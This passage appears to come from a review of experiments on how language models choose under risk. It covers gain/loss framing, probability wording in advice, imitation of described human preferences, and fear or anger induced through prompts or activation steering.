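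Expected utility theory can explain caution that grows with the stakes, because a gamble between $5 million and $15 million is very large compared with ordinary savings. Claude Sonnet 5 valued that gamble at about $7.6 million, somewhat less than the $8.7 million it would be worth to someone with logarithmic utility and no other wealth. The model valued a gamble between $5 and $15 at $9, and that caution is harder to justify for anyone with savings.

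## Framing, realistic scenarios and emotion

Most of the gambles so far had stated prizes and probabilities. Real decisions usually come as stories, which a model has to turn into a list of possible outcomes, a probability for each, and a goal that ranks them before it can calculate anything. Wording can affect all three. A model that frames the problem in terms of losses may do the arithmetic perfectly and still choose differently than it would have if it had framed the problem in terms of gains.

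Reasoning protects a choice from the effects of wording only if it corrects this setup. It often seems to do so for bare gambles. Among the 20 models Ge and colleagues tested, gain or loss wording hardly affected the reasoning models, and GPT-4 Turbo's score on STEER's reflection-effect questions more than doubled when it explained its reasoning. The protection is much less reliable in realistic scenarios.

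### One storm, described twice

Suppose a storm threatens 600 pieces of equipment. In one prompt, the sure plan saves 200 pieces, and the risky plan has a 1-in-3 chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves none. In another prompt, the sure plan loses 400 pieces, and the risky plan has a 1-in-3 chance of losing none and otherwise loses all 600. As in Kahneman and Tversky's paired problem, the final outcomes are the same in both prompts. If only the remaining equipment matters, it is therefore a contradiction to strictly prefer the sure plan in one prompt and the risky plan in the other.

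A chain of thought can produce that contradiction without any error in arithmetic:

| What the model compares | "Saved" wording (sure, risky) | "Lost" wording (sure, risky) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number | 200, 200: a tie | 400, 400: a tie |
| Square root of the number in the prompt | 14.1, 8.2: sure plan | −20, −16.3: risky plan |
| Square root of the number left at the end | 14.1, 8.2: sure plan | 14.1, 8.2: sure plan |

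The two plans have the same average outcome, so a model that compares averages makes no mistake by choosing either one, but the wording can then determine its choice. If the risky plan had a 40% chance of success, its average would be better in both prompts (240 saved against 200, or 360 lost against 400). The model would then choose consistently even if it never identified the prompts as equivalent.

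To recognize that the two versions are equivalent, the model has to include a step such as "losing 400 leaves 200" in its reasoning. The prompt "Let's think step by step" doesn't specify that step. Experimenters also usually present the two versions in separate conversations, so the model can't detect that its answers conflict.

In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave six models four scenarios of this kind, including the storm, and had them answer directly. Every model chose the sure option less often under loss wording, by 27 to 79 percentage points. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 100% to 38%, and Llama 4 Maverick's fell from 84% to 5%. The experiment included no reasoning models, so it does not show whether reasoning can overcome an effect this large.

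More information about the options did not always narrow the gap. In other runs, the models could open up to four of seven information cards, on topics such as cost, timing and the worst case. With two cards, the gap was smaller in every model. With four, GPT-4o-mini's gap was 66 points, up from 60 with no cards. Most of the cards also contained reasons against the risky option, so the gap may have narrowed partly because the sure option looked better.

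Some pairs of wordings may not be exactly equivalent. In a disease outbreak scenario, one version stated that 200 people are saved and the other that 400 people will die. A reader who takes these to mean "at least 200" and "at least 400" faces two different sure options. With cards available, nearly all of the remaining gap in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from this scenario, which also closely resembles a famous textbook problem.

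### Rewriting the probability

Users who ask for advice choose their own wording. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes. In one, the user is considering investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The prompt gave either a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome or a 40% chance that there would not be one. Seven models had to answer yes, no or uncertain.

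The recommendation changed with the wording in 32.4% of cases. Nearly all of these changes were to or from "uncertain", and the recommendation switched directly between yes and no in only 0.6% of cases. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which normally reason before they answer, changed their advice in 33.4% and 32.6% of cases, about the average. Qwen3-VL-235B, whose replies included visible reasoning, changed least (21.6%), and GPT-4o-mini changed most (63.3%).

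Zhang and colleagues then tried two remedies on three of the models. When they rewrote the prompt to state both the chance of success and the chance of failure, changes fell from 34.2% to 6.7%. When they instead told the models to identify both probabilities and disregard the phrasing, changes fell only to 22.8%.

The rewriting turned both wordings into the same sentence, so the models received the same prompt twice. The remaining 6.7% is close to the rate at which they gave different answers when an identical prompt was repeated (7.1%). This makes rewriting a practical fix, but it doesn't show that a model can answer consistently when the wording differs.

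The instruction is a better test of that ability, but the reply format put the recommendation first and the explanation last. A model without built-in reasoning therefore could not write out both probabilities before giving its advice.

### Seven scenarios with equal expected values

Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, tested whether models that reasoned were cautious about gains and risk-taking about losses, as prospect theory predicts. He wrote six scenarios and translated one into French. Each offered three options with the same expected value: a sure 0.5 points, a 50% chance of 1 point, and a 25% chance of 2 points. In the gain versions, the points represented an advance. In the loss versions, they represented further decline prevented in the three civilian scenarios, and control secured over territory or trade routes in the international ones.

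The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, o3, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended thinking. Each answered every version 25 times. Payne scored the options 0, 1 and 2 from least to most risky. The effect is the average score for losses minus the average for gains, so a positive effect means more risk-taking with losses. The largest possible effect is 2.

| Scenario | Chose the sure option, gains | Chose the sure option, losses | Effect, lowest to highest model |
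|---|---|---|---|
| Business merger | 62% | 66% | −0.24 to 0.12 |
| Career change | 42% | 87% | −0.60 to −0.37 |
| Championship game | 89% | 8% | 1.40 to 1.84 |
| Naval crisis | 55% | 24% | 0.23 to 0.44 |
| Border dispute | 68% | 25% | 0.24 to 0.64 |
| Border dispute, in French | 40% | 25% | −0.16 to 0.45 |
| Trade route | 82% | 88% | −0.36 to 0.08 |

The effects varied far more with the scenario than with the model. Differences between scenarios account for about 94% of the variation among the 35 effects, or about 80% without the championship scenario. In the career scenario, every model reversed the human pattern. Payne states in the abstract that military scenarios produced much larger effects than civilian ones, but by far the largest effect came from a sports scenario.

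Extended thinking made no systematic difference. Claude's framing effect was 1.80 without it and 1.68 with it in the championship scenario, and 0.64 and 0.56 in the border dispute. But Payne asked every model for a rationale as well as a decision, and the rationale comes first in the replies he prints, so all five models were probably reasoning before they chose. The experiment is good evidence that framing effects can persist when models reason, but without direct answers for comparison, it can't show whether reasoning made the effects smaller.

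Every option in these scenarios had the same expected value, so calculating it could not settle the choice. The models did the calculation in 70–80% of replies about the merger and the career change, about half of those about the championship, and 20–35% of those about the international crises, except for o3, which calculated correctly in about 85% of the crisis replies. In one of these, o3 found the tie and sent in forces, arguing that negotiating would reward the other state's incursion, while in another it found the same tie and negotiated because that guaranteed a gain. Because the options were tied, the results don't show that wording would override a clear advantage in expected value.

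Payne also gave GPT-4o and o3 versions of the problem in mathematical notation, with no story. Both models were indifferent between the options in nearly every reply, and when he made them choose, they took the sure option every time, for both gains and losses. He concludes that the bias comes from the language. However, o3's replies indicate that the notation also specified a linear value function, which makes indifference the correct answer. The forced choices are more informative because they show that both models broke the tie the same way in either frame.

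### When the context is a good reason

Some of these changes in choice are easy to defend. In the championship scenario, the game is tied with two minutes left in the gain version, but the team is 15 points behind in the loss version, so the two versions describe different situations.

Suppose the coach cares only about winning the title, and the stated points decide the game. In a tied game, the sure half-point is enough to win. If winning has a utility of 1 and not winning has a utility of 0, the three options have expected utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, although their expected points are equal. When the team is 15 points behind, none of the stated payoffs can win the game, so all three options have an expected utility of 0. A coach who suspects that an all-out attack might do better than the stated odds loses nothing by trying it. GPT-4o reasoned much like this in one reply, calling the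 attack the only realistic chance of changing the result. The largest framing effect in the experiment is therefore consistent with all four axioms.

Choosing differently between the two versions is harder to defend in the border dispute. In both, the other state has occupied the same disputed region, and each option yields the same amount of territory. The loss version describes the land as rightfully ours and under threat, while the gain version describes the crisis as an opportunity. The leader's state already claims the region in both versions, so a leader who cares more about recovering land than acquiring it has little reason to choose differently. The effects in this scenario, 0.24 to 0.64, are probably a better measure of framing than those in the championship scenario.

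The advice scenarios fall in between. The user with the startup doesn't say how much the investment might return or how painful losing $8,000 would be, so the model has to guess. A user who mentions the chance of failure may be signalling doubt, and a good adviser could reasonably take that into account. Zhang and colleagues accept that some variation may be justified when a prompt leaves out preferences or context.

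Even when a written chain of thought doesn't change the model's choice, it can show which goal the model inferred from the story, so a reader can check whether the user has that goal. This helps only if the stated goal drove the choice, and the experiments on unfaithful reasoning give some reason to doubt that it did.

### Preference or imitation

A model that is more cautious about losses may have something like a stable preference, or it may be copying the behaviour of people in its training data or prompt. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested for imitation in two non-reasoning models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B. They told the models that two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, were worth exactly the same, but that people preferred, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas.

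The models then chose between a sure amount in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal chances. People's preference swayed 37.5% of the models' choices when the sure amount was 10, and 17% when it was 5, even though taking 5 meant giving up half of the lottery's expected value.

In a second experiment, the models read that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone who values the currencies equally would make the same choice, so it is not evidence of a preference for Tenits. This statement still influenced the models about as much as the first set had. Yechiam and Tarabeih read GPT-4o's replies and found that it had inferred a human preference for the currency in every one. The model makes this mistake when it interprets the facts, before any arithmetic, so a longer calculation from the same premise would not correct it.

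Loss aversion was measured with coin flips that won $6 or lost $2 or more. The coefficient λ was the average of two ratios: $6 divided by the largest loss the model accepted, and $6 divided by the smallest loss it refused. A model that accepted a $3 loss but refused a $4 loss would have a λ of 1.75.

Before the coin flips, the models received either no paper or the abstract of one of three meta-analyses of human loss aversion. GPT-4o's λ was 1.09 with no paper, 1.79 after the abstract by Brown and colleagues, who had found strong loss aversion, and 1.04 after an abstract that reported almost none. The full papers had a smaller effect, with λ at 1.52 and 1.08. Qwen's λ changed much less, from 1.05 to 1.17 between the same two abstracts.

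A coefficient that moves this far is unlikely to reflect a stable preference. But the prompt had told the models to answer using only the information provided, so they were partly following an instruction. A more convincing experiment left out that instruction. It described fictitious participants as either loss-averse or gain-seeking, and the models shifted in the same direction. Qwen's λ was 1.74 after the loss-averse description and about 0.94 after the gain-seeking one. The number of people described, 43 or 10,583, made no significant difference, although a sample of 43 is much weaker evidence about people in general.

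Yechiam and Tarabeih also tried a remedy that psychologists use with people, having GPT-4o decide on all the coin flips together instead of one after another. The description of other people's choices then affected its answers only when the possible gain and loss were equal, where copying those choices did not lower the expected value. Seeing the bets side by side may make it easier to apply one rule to all of them, much as a list of sure amounts does.

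### Reasoning with and without an induced emotion

Tak and colleagues ran the most direct test of reasoning against the opposing influence of emotion. They measured how several models chose with thinking on or off, then tried to make the models behave as if afraid or angry.

Their baseline was a set of choices between sure amounts of $10 to $100 and gambles with expected values 5–15% higher or lower. One choice might be between $50 for certain and a 40% chance of $138, which has an expected value of $55.20. The square-root chooser would refuse every gamble in the set, so the test separates caution from risk neutrality well. Thinking made the models' choices follow expected value much more closely, as the previous section described. With thinking on, Qwen3-4B's fitted value exponent ρ was about 1, so it valued gains almost in proportion to their size.

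Models with thinking on also did better on tests of the four axioms, though some of these tests were easy. The published example for independence is a choice between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. Anyone who prefers more money to less will get this right, including people who violate independence in harder problems. The prompts for independence and continuity also included an instruction to maximise monetary gain.

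Reasoning helped less when the model had to decide for itself what an object was worth. Qwen3-4B, with thinking on, named the lowest price at which it would sell everyday objects such as a mug and the highest price it would pay for them. Its selling prices averaged $5.17 and its buying prices $7.89, whereas people usually ask more for an object than they would pay for it. Telling the model that the object was an unexpected gift and that someone wanted to buy it did not close the gap.

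Tak and colleagues induced emotions in two ways. In one, the prompt told the model to pretend to feel an emotion and gave examples of how to express it. In the other, they left the prompt alone and added a vector associated with the emotion to the model's internal activations as it generated text. For fear, Qwen3-4B's results with thinking on were:

| | No emotion | Fear in the prompt | Fear in the activations |
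|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble or sure gain | follows expected value | almost never gambles | gambles less, but still responds to expected value |
| Value exponent ρ | about 1 | extreme and unstable | falls from about 0.95 to 0.8 as the vector gets stronger |
| Loss aversion λ | about 1 | refuses every bet, so no estimate | rises from about 1 to 1.5 |

If the model treats probabilities as stated, an exponent of 0.95 makes a 50% chance of $100 worth about $48, and an exponent of 0.8 makes it worth about $42. With a λ of 1.5 and no other caution, the model accepts a 50% chance of losing $8 only if it has an equal chance of gaining at least $12. These changes are moderate, whereas fear in the prompt nearly eliminated gambling, even when the wording was mild. Anger in the prompt made the model gamble more, even when the gamble had the lower expected value.

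The sample replies suggest why the prompt had such a strong effect. In one example, Qwen3-8B had to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. With no emotion in the prompt, it ended up indifferent. With fear in the prompt, it interpreted the prompt as a request to pretend to be a frightened human, reasoned about what such a person would do, and chose $100 today. The prompt had changed the goal of its reasoning. This is closer to role priming than to a loss of rationality, and a better reasoner would probably play the part more thoroughly.

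Emotion seems to have a much weaker effect when the prompt evokes it without telling the model to act on it. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had small open models write a short scene that would make someone angry, without naming the emotion. The models then drew 100 cards from four decks, two of which paid more per card but lost money in the long run. On average, the induced emotion did not significantly change how they played. Anger made the models less sensitive to penalties only in some combinations of model and agent design. Unlike in Tak and colleagues' gambles, the models had to learn the odds from experience, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

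Changing the activations avoids the role-play, but it can damage the reasoning. At high strengths, Qwen3-4B's choices became less responsive to expected value. In a sample reply to the same question about $100 today, Qwen3-8B repeatedly misread the task as asking which option was worse, broke off its reasoning mid-sentence without settling the matter, and then answered "B". A cautious choice after such reasoning may reflect confusion more than risk aversion.
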